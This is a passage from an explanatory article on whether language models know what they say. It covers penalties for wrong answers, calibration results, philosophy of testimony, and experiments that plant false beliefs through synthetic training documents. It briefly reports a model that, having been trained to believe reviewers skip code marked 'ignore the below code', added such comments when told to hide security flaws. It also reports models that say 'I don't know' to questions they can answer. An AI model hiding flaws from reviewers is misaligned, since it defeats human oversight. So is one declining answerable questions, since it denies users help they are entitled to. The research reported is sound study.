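which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 0.75 the penalty is 3. Answering with 90% confidence then pays 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points on average, and answering with 60% confidence pays 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. The blind guess at Ellwood's birthday costs almost 3 points.

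Under this rule, the calibrated model in the example would score 60 points by answering only the hundred questions on which it was 90% confident, but zero by answering all 200. The overconfident model would also choose those hundred questions, get 25 of them wrong, and score zero.

Some exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that a model should be told the penalty before it answers, so that it can adjust to the stakes. The right confidence threshold for answering depends on the use, since an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than a wrong weight limit for a lift. But users rarely state a threshold, so a model that declines appropriately on tests that state one may still guess in ordinary conversation.

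### How well current models decline

Kalai and colleagues (2026) tried this on four leading models of late 2025, using the 4,326 short factual questions of SimpleQA. They first gave the models only the questions, then repeated the questions with a statement that declining would earn half a point, which is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5 and a penalty of 1. The shares of wrong and declined answers in the table are calculated from the published scores, so they may be off by about a percentage point.

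| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score at penalty 1, rule not stated | Score at penalty 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

All four models did better when they could see the rule, and they declined more often as the threshold rose to 0.75 and 0.9, so their willingness to answer depends to some extent on the stakes. But at both thresholds all four scored below zero, which is worse than a program that declines every question. A negative score at 0.75 means that fewer than three quarters of the answers a model gave were right, although the rule made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence.

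Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way to reduce guessing. The model answers each question twice, then judges whether the two answers agree, and declines to answer if they don't. Without a stated rule, this cut Grok 4's wrong answers from about 47% of the questions to 15%, but it also cut its right answers from 49% to 36%, so its score would fall if only accuracy counted. With the rule stated, the procedure raised every model's score at every penalty.

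GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, shows a similar pattern on AA-Omniscience. The website Live in the Future reports that it reached 57% accuracy, the highest up to then, with a hallucination rate of nearly nine in ten. That rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, so GPT-5.5 got a little under 39% of all questions wrong. High accuracy does not require so much guessing, since a model that declined to answer the questions GPT-5.5 got wrong, and otherwise responded the same way, would have the same accuracy and a hallucination rate of zero.

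Some of the overconfidence comes from post-training, the training that follows pretraining. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) report that rewarding a model only for right answers improves its performance on difficult questions, but often worsens its calibration and makes it give more wrong answers in other subjects. Such a reward doesn't penalise guessing. They instead have the model state a numerical confidence with its answer, and add a reward based on the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong).

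The Brier score gives the lowest average penalty when a model's stated confidence matches its chance of being right. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24 for stating 60% and 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33 for stating 90%. Damani and colleagues found that adding this score to the training reward improved both accuracy and calibration. Post-training therefore need not make models worse at declining, and it produced the refusals about Michael Batkin. When given "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as raw text to continue, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed it with "Pickleball".

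A well-calibrated model can also mislead users through its wording. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) imagines a model that is 70% confident in each of 50 trivia answers and gets 35 of them right. It is perfectly calibrated, but it phrases every answer as "The answer is X", so the user has no warning that 15 are wrong. DeVilling blames human raters, who in his view prefer complete and confident answers to hedged ones. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), a review, likewise lists rewards for confident responses among the causes of overconfidence. The explanation is plausible, but DeVilling supports it with examples and earlier studies and does not measure the effect himself.

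Ferrando and colleagues measured one form of stated confidence by asking Gemma 2 whether it was sure it knew a given player, film, city or song, allowing only "yes" or "no" as answers. The model leaned towards "yes" even for names it knew nothing about. Strengthening the name features moved the answers only slightly in the expected direction. The network's internal activity distinguished known from unknown names far better than its answers did.

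### Grounds or familiarity

Two explanations fit the replies about Jordan and Batkin. The model may monitor its own grounds, meaning that something in the network registers whether it has learned the particular fact. Or it may only register how familiar the name is. Both explanations predict the same replies here, because the training text is full of Jordan's basketball career and contains nothing about Batkin.

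The explanations make different predictions when a model's familiarity with a person doesn't match what it knows about them. A familiarity signal should be equally strong for every question about Karpathy, including questions that the training text never answered. A signal that tracks whether the model has grounds for an answer should be strong when the question is about his field and weak when it asks for a paper the model can't recall. It should also be strong when the question asks for the one fact the model has learned thoroughly about an obscure person.

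The Karpathy example suggests that the known-name features track familiarity, since his name activated them even though the model named a paper he had not written. But this is only one example, and the features were less active for Karpathy than for Jordan. They may track how much the model has learned about a person, which is more than mere familiarity but less than grounds for a particular answer.

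Gottesman and Geva (2024) provide some evidence for this in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*. They trained a probe, a small program that predicts from a model's internal representation of a name how many questions about it the model would answer correctly. Across six older models, its predictions correlated with actual accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68, while popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views, correlated at only 0.25 to 0.32. Page views are a crude measure because a few celebrities attract enormous numbers of them. Using the logarithm of page views almost closed the gap in one test, on biographies written by the model Vicuna 13B (0.66 against 0.65), but the probe remained ahead in all the others. So the representation of a name contains more information about what a model has learned than the person's fame does. The probe still gives only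 one estimate per name, which cannot distinguish a question about Karpathy's field from one about his papers.

Ferrando and colleagues came closer to the particular question by looking at the network's activity after the whole question and just before the answer. In an earlier conversational model, Gemma 2B, they found a feature that was more active before wrong answers than before right ones. On ordinary web text it was active in phrases such as "his condition was not disclosed". For a right and a wrong answer picked at random, the feature was more active before the wrong one about 73% of the time, where chance would give 50%. This is what one would expect if the model monitored its grounds to some degree. However, the answers compared were about different names, so part of the 73% could reflect how well the model knew each name.

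The forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* reports another test, on a fact the model had wrong. When prompted in Arabic, the model confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and steering with name-recognition features works on this false belief as it does on true ones. The features evidently do not track truth. This fits both explanations, since a person can also be familiar with the Eiffel Tower, or have apparent grounds for a claim about it, and be wrong.

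Having a model answer twice tests the particular answer more than the model's familiarity with the name. If a model names a different Karpathy paper each time, the disagreement shows that it is guessing, even if it knows Karpathy's name well. Answering twice improved all four models, which suggests that their single answers left usable information about their own uncertainty unused. The procedure would not catch a model that gives the same wrong answer each time, such as one that always names the ImageNet paper.

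The evidence so far that a model tracks how much it has learned about a name is stronger than the evidence that it tracks whether it has grounds for each claim. A direct test would vary familiarity and facts independently. Researchers could train a model on many passages that mention Michael Batkin but never his sport, then ask which sport he plays. A model that tracks familiarity should start to name one, while a model that tracks grounds should keep declining. Gottesman and Geva did something similar when they trained LLaMA 2 on Wikipedia articles about certain people and things. The probe's estimates rose for those names and tended to fall for others. But Wikipedia articles supply facts as well as familiarity, so the result fits both explanations.

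## What a model learns from text as inherited testimony

The American philosopher L. A. Paul discusses a chatbot that correctly gives Okayama, a city in western Japan, as the location of the Koraku-en Garden. Most people who know where the garden is have never been there and instead read about it in a guidebook or heard about it from a friend. Philosophers call this learning from testimony, which covers any case of telling someone that something is so, not only statements in court. A chatbot without search also gets its answer from other people's words, so if it knows where the garden is, it might know it in the way most people do. But testimony normally involves a speaker and a hearer, and it is debatable whether there is a hearer when a program adjusts a network's weights to fit a passage of text.

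### From the garden to the answer

The chain begins with people who have seen the garden, such as the gardeners who work there and visitors who travel to it from Okayama station. Guidebook writers go themselves or ask the tourist office, and bloggers and encyclopedia editors copy from the guidebooks. A developer's software collects their pages with a vast number of others and filters them into a training corpus. During pretraining, the network learns from these pages to predict "Okayama" as the garden's location, much as it learns to predict "Paris" as the capital of France. When a user asks where the garden is, the software samples "Okayama".

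The pretraining loss does not depend on who wrote the text. A sentence about a garden affects the weights in the same way whether the head gardener wrote it or a blogger who has never been there, unless the surrounding text differs. Training can also separate a claim from its date. If a guidebook gives the admission fee on page 80 and its year of publication on page 2, the two may end up in separate training sequences, and the model may later give the old fee as the current one.

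OpenAI's GPT-5-mini wrote the articles in LLMpedia, an experimental encyclopedia, from its weights alone, so they show what a model can retain. Five of them describe the same garden under different spellings: *Koraku-en*, *Kōraku-en*, *Korakuen Garden*, *Kōrakuen Garden* and *Kōrakuen*. All five place it in Okayama, and four give its area as about 13 hectares. Three date it to 1700 and two to 1687. Both dates have a basis, since the local lord, Ikeda Tsunamasa, had his retainer Tsuda Nagatada begin the garden in 1687, and the work finished in 1700. But each summary box gives a single year without marking it as the start or the completion. Only one box credits Nagatada, and another lists a Yamada Sōko as an inspiration. A summary box leaves little room for qualifications, so the weights may hold more than these entries show.

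Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, expects training to preserve patterns that recur across many texts more consistently than particulars such as exact quotations, catalogue numbers and lists of authors. This is a prediction, not a measured result, and some particulars do survive. He also expects models to lose much of the information about where a claim came from and what counted against it. *Semantic Knowledge Technologies* (2026) notes that a reader can extract claims from a model's output, but nothing in the output points to a source for them.

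Researchers with access to a training corpus can sometimes recover part of a claim's history. Šekrst's *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) does this for the stock phrases in which chatbots deny having a mind. She examined four training corpora and about 90,000 continuations generated by two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo 2. The denials were almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the much smaller set of example dialogues that developers used afterwards. Šekrst argues that a model's report about itself is evidence only if it refers to the state in question and that state causes it. A denial learned from scripted dialogues reflects what the scriptwriters wanted, unlike "Okayama", which derives indirectly from what visitors to the garden saw.

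### Reasons to trust the speaker

Theories of testimony disagree about what a hearer needs besides the speaker's word. David Hume argued in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that we trust reports only because experience has shown us that facts usually match them. Philosophers call his view reductionism, because it reduces the authority of testimony to that of perception, memory and inference. DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, compares hearing that the main road is closed from a friend who has always been truthful with hearing it from a new neighbour you know nothing about. A reductionist holds that you are justified in believing the friend but not the neighbour, even if you have no reason to distrust the neighbour.

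Elizabeth Fricker, a defender of reductionism, holds that a hearer should always assess whether the speaker is sincere and competent on the subject. She describes this as finding the best explanation of what the speaker said. If a friend claims to have seen flying saucers, the friend may be joking, confused or right, and the hearer should believe the claim only if the friend's sincerity and competence best explain it.

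Nothing in pretraining obviously corresponds to Fricker's assessment. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026) points out that a model's answers may sound expert even though the model has done no source criticism or assessment of testimony. A defender of the model could reply that agreement between texts serves the same purpose. On this view, the model learns "Okayama" because correct statements about the garden's location agree, while mistakes tend to differ from one another.

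How good this reply is depends on whether the texts are independent. Suppose there are ten equally likely cities, and each guidebook names the right one 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. If one guidebook names Okayama, the probability that it is right is 90%. If three independent guidebooks name it, the probability is

0.9³ / (0.9³ + 9 × (0.1/9)³) ≈ 99.998%

But if two of the three copied the other, it is still 90%. Pretraining does not distinguish these cases. Developers often remove duplicate pages, but a guidebook's claim may remain in many rewritten versions.

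The chatbot's user has better prospects on this theory, because she may have found that chatbots are right about famous places, which is the kind of positive reason Hume wanted. But her reason concerns the chatbot's record, and it would apply equally to a machine that nobody thinks of as a speaker. DuVall concludes that language models are not credible ordinary testifiers under reductionism, its main rival, or a combination of the two. He allows that they can be credible experts under the right conditions, and he considers the motives of the companies that own them as one possible explanation of the difference.

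### A default right to believe

The philosopher C. A. J. Coady objected in *Testimony* (1992) that nobody could carry out the check Hume describes. Each of us has personally confirmed only a tiny fraction of the reports we accept. If "experience" also includes what other people have observed, we know about most of it through testimony, so Hume's argument is circular. Coady concluded that testimony is a basic source of knowledge, as perception is. Tyler Burge argued in "Content Preservation" (1993) that a person has a right to accept an intelligible statement presented as true, even by a stranger, unless she has stronger reasons not to.

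The view that hearers have a default right to believe what they are told seems to suit a language model better. Children learn place names from their parents long before they can judge anyone's honesty, and pretraining is just as uncritical. But the default right lapses when the hearer meets a defeater, information that counts against the claim or its source. A child who hears that a guidebook's map has a misprint can stop relying on the map. In pretraining, a printed correction is only another passage. It may change the model's answer, but a hundred websites repeating the mistake may influence it more.

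Burge's view could also give the user a right to believe the chatbot. He reasons that intelligible statements normally come from a rational source, or from a resource that reason can use, and the chatbot's answer about the garden is intelligible. But the birthdays it makes up are just as intelligible. A user who knows this has a defeater for its answers about obscure people, though perhaps not for its answers about famous gardens.

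If the right survives, the user may receive testimony secondhand. Burge compares a chain of speakers to memory in a long proof, which preserves an earlier step without adding to its justification. The model might similarly preserve what the visitors wrote about Okayama. This view is harder to maintain when a model combines several texts into a sentence that no one has put forward. If the model names a designer whom no text connects with the garden, no earlier speaker had knowledge that the answer could preserve.

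### The teacher who doesn't believe her lesson

Many philosophers have thought of testimony as a bucket brigade, in which nobody can pass on water she doesn't have. On this view, a speaker can't pass on knowledge she lacks. Jennifer Lackey challenged this with the case of Stella, a primary-school teacher and devout creationist. Stella rejects evolution on faith, but she thinks a teacher should present what the evidence supports, so she tells her pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. Lackey argues that the pupils come to know this from Stella, even though Stella doesn't believe it and so doesn't know it herself.

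In *Learning from Words* (2008), Lackey concludes that testimony depends on whether the speaker's statements are reliable, not on what the speaker believes. She adds that the hearer needs some positive reason to trust the source. This combination is often called dualism, and DuVall finds that language models fall short by this standard too.

Lackey's example shows the most promising way for knowledge to pass through a training corpus, because the model does not need to know anything. It relays what the guidebooks say to the user, as Stella relays what the biology textbooks say to her pupils. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, likewise argues that models reliably transmit information without having the reasons for it, which other people have already established. He worries that users who settle for reliable answers will lose the habit of understanding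 the reasons, leaving fewer people able to establish new ones.

A critic can object that Stella contributes far more than a relay. She understands that fossils count as evidence, prefers the textbook to the sermon when preparing her lesson, and would teach something else if biologists changed their minds. Her statements are reliable because she uses this judgement. Lackey could answer that reliability is enough, however it arises. But reliability alone does not make something a testifier, since a thermometer is reliable and no one thinks that it testifies.

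Lackey's definition does not settle whether a language model's output counts as testimony either. Bell (2026) notes in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* that most accounts require the speaker to intend to communicate. Lackey is more permissive, since she allows that someone can learn by testimony from a diary its author meant for nobody. But the diarist was expressing her own thoughts, and it is far from clear that a network does anything similar when its software samples "Okayama."

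### Giving one's word

Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman separately developed the assurance view of testimony in 2005. A footprint in the garden is evidence that somebody walked there, whatever that person intended. But when a visitor tells a friend where the garden is, she gives her word, and on the assurance view the friend's reason to believe her is that she has taken responsibility for the truth of what she says. If she is wrong, the friend can hold it against her.

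Guidebook writers offer this assurance to their readers, but nobody addresses a network in training, which is more like a person overhearing a conversation at the next table. Lackey used eavesdroppers to criticise the assurance view. Someone who overhears where a garden is can learn it as well as the person being told, so the assurance seems unnecessary for knowledge. If she is right, knowledge is not prevented from passing through a corpus because nobody addressed the network, but the assurance view cannot explain how it passes.

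The user does not receive second-hand assurance either. When someone challenges a tourist's claim about the garden, the tourist can pass the challenge on to the guide who told him, and the guide then has to defend the claim. A chatbot's user can't do this with the thousands of people whose writing affected the answer, because none of them vouched for it to her. Whether the company that runs the chatbot vouches for the answer is a separate question.

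### Corrections that survive training

Reynolds argues that a model inherits the products of testimony without the standing of a testifier. It neither trusts a speaker under shared standards, as a normal hearer does, nor takes responsibility for what it says. But it can still benefit from other people's checking. For example, if a guidebook sent travellers to the wrong city, they would complain and the publisher would correct the next edition. Text corrected many times in this way is more accurate, so a model trained on it gives more accurate answers even though it has never checked anything.

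Reynolds calls this inherited constraint derivative answerability. A model's answers have it only if the human writers corrected their claims against the facts and the effects of those corrections survived the selection of texts and the training. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald have defended another kind of inheritance, in which a model's new sentences have meaning because its output depends on how intelligible the human texts in its training were. Their condition is weaker than Reynolds's because intelligible text can be completely false.

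The difference is clearest between a corpus of measurements and one of propaganda. Suppose inspectors weigh a region's harvest each year, test their scales, and withdraw any figure that fails a recount. The government meanwhile publishes bulletins with its own figures, which its editors revise to match the official plan whenever it changes. Both kinds of text are plentiful and consistent, and a network could learn either equally well. Both are also corrected, but only the inspectors correct their figures to match the harvest.

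In a year when the harvest happens to match the plan, a model trained on the bulletins gives the right figure. On Reynolds's account, that figure still isn't answerable to the harvest, because the bulletins would have been the same if the harvest had been different. He therefore distinguishes answerability from reliability, the share of answers that are right. Even if a model is trained on the inspectors' figures, its answers may not reflect the recounts if a developer's filter removes the withdrawal notices or if human raters reward answers that sound more confident.

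Reynolds's condition is hard to check because developers rarely publish their full training corpora. Most corpora presumably contain both careful measurement and propaganda, so the verdict may vary from one claim to the next. He expects closed-book answers to be strongest where dense and stable text is a good guide to the facts, and weak on recent events, obscure sources and new measurements. He proposes experiments to test predictions like these but has not yet run them on real systems. The garden's location is an easy case because the garden hasn't moved and many people have checked where it is. If it had moved last month, past corrections wouldn't help, and the answer would need live answerability, which is a route by which a present fact can still change it.

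### Judging the answer

Users can seldom inspect how a claim passed through a corpus, so they have to judge the answer itself. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) examines five ways people decide whether to believe what they read online and argues that chatbots frustrate all five.

People often rely on a source's authority. Magnus denies that a chatbot could have any, because it has a model of discourse and no independent model of the world. He accepts that Othello-GPT represents the board, but notes that it trained only on games, whereas a chatbot's knowledge of the game would be mixed with everything else people write, including essays on Shakespeare's play. This explains why a chatbot may be wrong, but it doesn't show that it must be. A model of what people write about Okayama will be accurate about the city's gardens to the extent that the writers were.

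Readers also judge by style and by plausibility. Someone who writes like a physicist usually knows some physics, but a chatbot can produce an expert's prose without an expert's accuracy. Magnus thinks plausibility helps only to reject absurd answers. When he asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a label from his own papers, it once attributed the thesis to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. A reader who knew only the thesis's name could see that two of the three were wrong. If the names had matched, the answer might still have been a guess, and the reader could not have told from its wording.

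Another method is to test a source on what one already knows and, if it does well, trust it on the rest. Magnus calls this calibration, meaning a check of the source's track record rather than a comparison of its stated confidence with its accuracy. When he asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, which appears in only a handful of papers, it at first answered that it had no information. When he asked first about inductive risk, a widely discussed related topic, it gave a fairly good answer, but then produced several paragraphs about the thesis that were often terrible. Trusting it on the thesis because it did well on inductive risk would have misled him. The example dates from 2023, but accuracy on well-known subjects remains a poor guide to accuracy on obscure ones.

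The last method is to consult several sources. Asking the same chatbot several times can help, because disagreement between its answers can expose a guess, as it did in the experiment by Kalai and colleagues. Magnus is therefore too pessimistic in thinking that this is little better than asking once. The LLMpedia entries, for example, agree on Okayama but disagree on the year, so a reader who compared them would know which detail to look up. Agreement between two chatbots, however, may only mean that they learned from the same websites.

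### Model output as an instrument reading

If none of the usual ways of trusting people works well for a language model, one could treat it as an instrument instead. A nurse can learn a patient's temperature from a thermometer without asking whether it is sincere, because she has reason to think its readings are accurate. Magnus ends with a warning from the sociologist Harry Collins against treating an instrument as a participant in social knowledge without a very good reason. Magnus also cites the philosopher Ori Freiman, who similarly distinguishes between beliefs that people get from technology and beliefs that they get from testimony.

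On the instrument view, a user can know from a model's output that the garden is in Okayama without settling whether the model has beliefs. She needs the output "Okayama" and evidence that such outputs are usually right.

An ordinary instrument responds to the thing it measures. Reynolds compares two ways of producing the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". A calibrated laboratory test can produce the figure because of the lead in the sample, and analysts can use its logs and reference standards to find mistakes. A language model without access to the sample may produce the same figure because such numbers are common in laboratory reports. The sentence means the same in both cases, but only the laboratory's figure depends on how much lead is in the sample.

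A closed-book answer is therefore closer to a reading of what people have written than to a reading of the garden. The information still comes from people's testimony, so the user relies on the writers to have told the truth and on the model to reproduce what they wrote. If texts are right about a certain kind of fact 98% of the time, the model reproduces them correctly 95% of the time, and the two kinds of error are independent, both succeed about 93% of the time. Testing the model against the texts would reveal the model's errors but not the writers'.

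As a compromise, Bell proposes modeling AI systems as if they were human testifiers to answer particular questions, such as when to defer to them, without claiming that they really testify. The method depends on choosing similarities that matter to the question. A record of accuracy may carry over from human witnesses to chatbots, but sincerity does not. In the garden example, a user could compare the chatbot with a well-read stranger to estimate its accuracy, but she could not expect it to name the guidebook it relied on, as the stranger might.

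*Semantic Knowledge Technologies* proposes a "large knowledge model" that would keep track of sources during training and give more weight to claims with better evidence. Its output would consist of references to recorded claims, so readers could trace every statement to its source. It is unknown whether such a model could write fluently or compete with models trained on far more text.

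## A false fact planted in training

A model that learned from guidebooks that the Koraku-en Garden is in Okayama would presumably have learned "Kyoto" if they had all placed it there. Researchers can test this by inventing false documents and training a model on them. In one experiment, they trained a model on thousands of such documents until it gave 450°F (232°C) as the standard oven temperature for cakes, instead of the usual 350°F (177°C).

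This seems to support a sceptic, because if a model repeats whatever its training text repeats, perhaps it doesn't know the true things it says either. The same experiments also bear on whether a model meets the belief condition for knowledge, because they measured how far the falsehood spread and how hard it was to remove.

### Planting a falsehood

In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) start with a detailed description of a world in which a false claim is true. A language model lists kinds of documents that might mention the claim, such as textbooks and news reports, then drafts the documents and revises them to fit the description. The researchers then train the target model on about 40,000 of these documents as if they were more pretraining text.

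Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted 24 falsehoods this way, one at a time, in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The documents for each falsehood totaled about 20 million tokens and cost about $80 to generate. Some of the falsehoods were plausible news from after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others contradicted the training data, for instance about a golfer's career move in 2022, or were plausible-sounding technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The most blatant included the claim that gravity follows an inverse-cube law, so that doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the force to an eighth, when it actually cuts it to a quarter.

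Repeating a sentence is weak evidence of belief, so Slocum and colleagues gave the models tasks that depended on the falsehood without mentioning it. They asked the cake model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the falsehood or the truth, and the researchers left out answers that didn't clearly fit either. The trained models generally used the planted claims, except the most blatantly false ones. Models trained on 40,000 paraphrases of the original description repeated the falsehood about as often on direct questions as models trained on more varied documents, but used it much less often on indirect ones.

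The models also stuck to most of the planted claims when challenged. Slocum and colleagues told them that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles, asked them to find the error in a text that contained the planted claim, and had a second model argue against them over four turns. Models that had only received the falsehood in their instructions often gave it up. Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, was about as likely to state the falsehood after 1,200 tokens of reasoning as after none. In one transcript it mentioned that 350°F was the common advice and still settled on 450°F.

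Blatant falsehoods were harder to plant. After training on the inverse-cube law, Claude 3.5 Haiku used it to solve a physics problem, but when Wang and colleagues described both laws and asked which was more likely, it chose the inverse-square law. Slocum and colleagues measured how probable each model found the false answer before training, and this accounted for about 60% of the variation in success between falsehoods on most tests. Planted claims typically began to appear in answers after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and more documents helped with the blatant ones. Planting false news from after the training data ended was the least impressive success. The researchers had chosen surprising real events, so a model that had not been trained on the false version often favoured it already.

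Wang and colleagues also trained a probe on the models' internal representations of correct and incorrect translations between Spanish and English. The probe then classified simple statements about cities and about which of two numbers is larger with 95% average accuracy. When they applied it to the planted claims, it classified many of the falsehoods as true and many of the corresponding truths as false.

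Slocum and colleagues then made it harder for a planted falsehood to pass as true. They planted 20 falsehoods and 20 truths in a smaller model and also tested 20 facts they had not planted. They trained each probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. A probe could not succeed just by detecting planted text, because half of that text was true. The probes identified most of the falsehoods, but they classified as true all of the false recent news and three of the five false claims about earlier events. The model may not have disbelieved even the falsehoods the probes identified, because the probes may have relied on words expressing surprise, which were more common in the invented documents than in ordinary web pages.

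### Whether training weighs sources

A person who reads that cakes need 450°F can ask who wrote it. The pretraining loss does not depend on the author, but a network could still learn to weigh sources if that helped it predict other text. A Wikipedia article, for example, is probably more useful for predicting other pages than an anonymous forum post.

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested this with meaningless tags. They gave famous people random aliases and introduced each alias in a line such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is the tag and "xyz" the alias. They then trained a model with 2.8 billion weights on lines with two different tags, mixed with questions and answers about the aliases, such as what xyz did ("Queen"). Lines with one tag always agreed with the answers,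 and lines with the other never did.

In the next stage, the model trained on new aliases, some introduced with each tag, without any questions. When the researchers asked about these aliases, the model did better on those that had come with the reliable tag. It had learned to predict both kinds of line equally well, so the tag affected the model's ability to use a line but not its ability to reproduce it. The effect was small but statistically significant, and it grew with the size of the model. However, when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with a third tag it had never seen than with the reliable one, and they could not explain why. The model had learned to treat the tags differently, but it is less clear that it had learned to treat the reliable tag as a sign of accuracy.

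Ordinary signs of credibility seem to matter less. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their invented documents in three versions, attributing the claims to well-known people and institutions, to believable fictional ones, or to nobody. All three planted the falsehoods equally well. Replacing technical language with plain language weakened the effect on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so it is unclear which change was responsible. It mattered far more that the documents agreed with one another and stated the claim clearly.

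These results are compatible. The tags used by Krasheninnikov and colleagues predicted perfectly whether a line was reliable, while the name of a famous university predicts much less in ordinary text. Slocum and colleagues also used so many documents that any small effect of credibility might have been hard to see. A more informative test would plant a claim with a few hundred documents from good sources and contradict it with the same number from bad ones.

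Experiments on attitudes give some indication of whether a model discounts text that nobody endorses. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten models on reactions to everyday events, written from the point of view of someone with a particular belief about themselves, such as being incapable. The models then chose answers that matched the trained belief more often than before training on a questionnaire about other kinds of response, such as how a person copes or explains what happened.

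Wu and colleagues presented the same sentences in four ways. In Llama 3.1 8B, the increase was 22 percentage points when the model trained on them as its own replies, 16.5 as the thoughts of someone called Sam, 13.8 as entries in the model's own thought record, and 11.2 as examples on a therapy worksheet. The worksheet examples had half the effect of the replies, even though nobody was asserting them. Text labelled as false would be a harder test, and training on a fact about ovens may have a different effect from training on an attitude. Still, the result suggests that quoting a sentence instead of stating it only partly reduces its effect in training.

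### Whether the planted claim is a belief

Wang and colleagues loosely define believing a fact as behaving consistently with it in a wide range of contexts. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose a stricter test, in which an internal state should meet four standards to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

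Accuracy requires the state to mostly match the facts in areas where the model can be expected to have information. The planted falsehoods don't count much against this, because a person with one mistaken belief still has beliefs. The probe's 95% score on simple statements also shows that something in Claude 3.5 Haiku distinguishes truths from falsehoods quite well.

Coherence requires a model's confidence in different claims to fit together. If it is confident that cakes need 450°F, it should have little confidence that they need 350°F. The cake model does fairly well, since the training changed its responses to both claims. The gravity model does badly, partly because it rejects the inverse-cube law when shown the alternative. The law also rules out stable planetary orbits, so it conflicts with the Earth's having circled the Sun for billions of years, which the model presumably learned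 from many texts.

Uniformity means that the model should represent truth in the same way whatever the subject. A probe trained on translations also worked on the planted claims about baking, so the model cannot represent the two very differently. But the stricter probes could distinguish most of the less plausible falsehoods from ordinary truths, so the uniformity is incomplete.

The standard of use requires the state to influence what the model does. The planted claims clearly affected oven code and budget estimates, but this doesn't show that the state the probe detects caused those effects. Researchers would have to alter the state and see whether the answers changed, as Ferrando and colleagues did with the features for known and unknown names. Wu and colleagues did this for their trained attitudes. They found a direction in the network's internal activity, added it to a model without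 the training, and reproduced part of the shift. The attitudes also affected unrelated tasks. On factual questions they could answer correctly, models trained on reactions from someone who feels incapable answered "I don't know" about three to six times as often as models trained on the opposite belief. A refusal may therefore reflect a trained attitude instead of a lack of information.

A model can also act on a claim that it rejects on reflection. Wang and colleagues planted the falsehood that human reviewers always skip computer code marked with a comment such as "ignore the below code". When told to hide security flaws in its code, the model sometimes added such comments. Yet it almost always identified the falsehood when it saw the true and false descriptions side by side. Similarly, a person may touch wood for luck while denying that it helps. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls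 such mixed cases "in-between believing", and the term suits the gravity model too. The more plausible claims are different. Someone who accepts that a model believes Einstein was born on 14 March has little reason to deny that the trained model believes cakes need 450°F, since the tests that would show the first belief also show the second.

### Five definitions of knowledge

A planted falsehood can't be knowledge, so a planted truth is a better test of whether a model's assertions answer to evidence. Wang and colleagues trained models on real news from after their training data ended and found that invented documents taught the news about as well as genuine articles did. Suppose a developer uses invented documents to teach a model that President Trump announced a $500 billion project called Stargate, which he did. The model's answer would be true and might pass every test of belief, but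 it would be based on fabricated documents.

*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) adapts five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models. The last column of the table applies them to this case.

| Definition | Philosopher | What a model needs | The planted truth about Stargate |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | Crispin Sartwell | A true claim that it holds with high confidence, along with everything that follows from it, and no conflicting belief | Passes if the claim has spread to related answers |
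| Justified true belief | Robert Nozick | A true, confident claim, and a rationale or a partial explanation of how the model reached it | Doubtful, since the explanation leads to fabricated documents |
| Knowledge as a basic notion | Timothy Williamson | The claim is in the model's "knowledge bank" | Unclear, because nobody has identified such a component |
| Intellectual virtue | Linda Zagzebski | A true, confident claim whose only cause is an aim at truth | Fails, since the same training would have instilled a falsehood |
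| Predictive accuracy | J. L. Austin | Probably a true belief, with true beliefs about its relevant consequences | Passes if the related predictions are right |

Sartwell does not count a lucky guess as a belief, because a belief has to belong to a system of beliefs. Fierro and colleagues' formalisation of his definition is too strict for people, because anyone who believed the axioms of arithmetic would have to believe every theorem that follows from them, including those nobody has proved. Models also fall short of it, since training tends to have less effect on topics further from the training data. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that when models were trained on liberal or conservative conversations, the shift in their answers shrank as the questions moved away from the training topics, though the training still affected results on a test of gender bias.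 The Austin version is more realistic because it requires only probable beliefs about relevant consequences.

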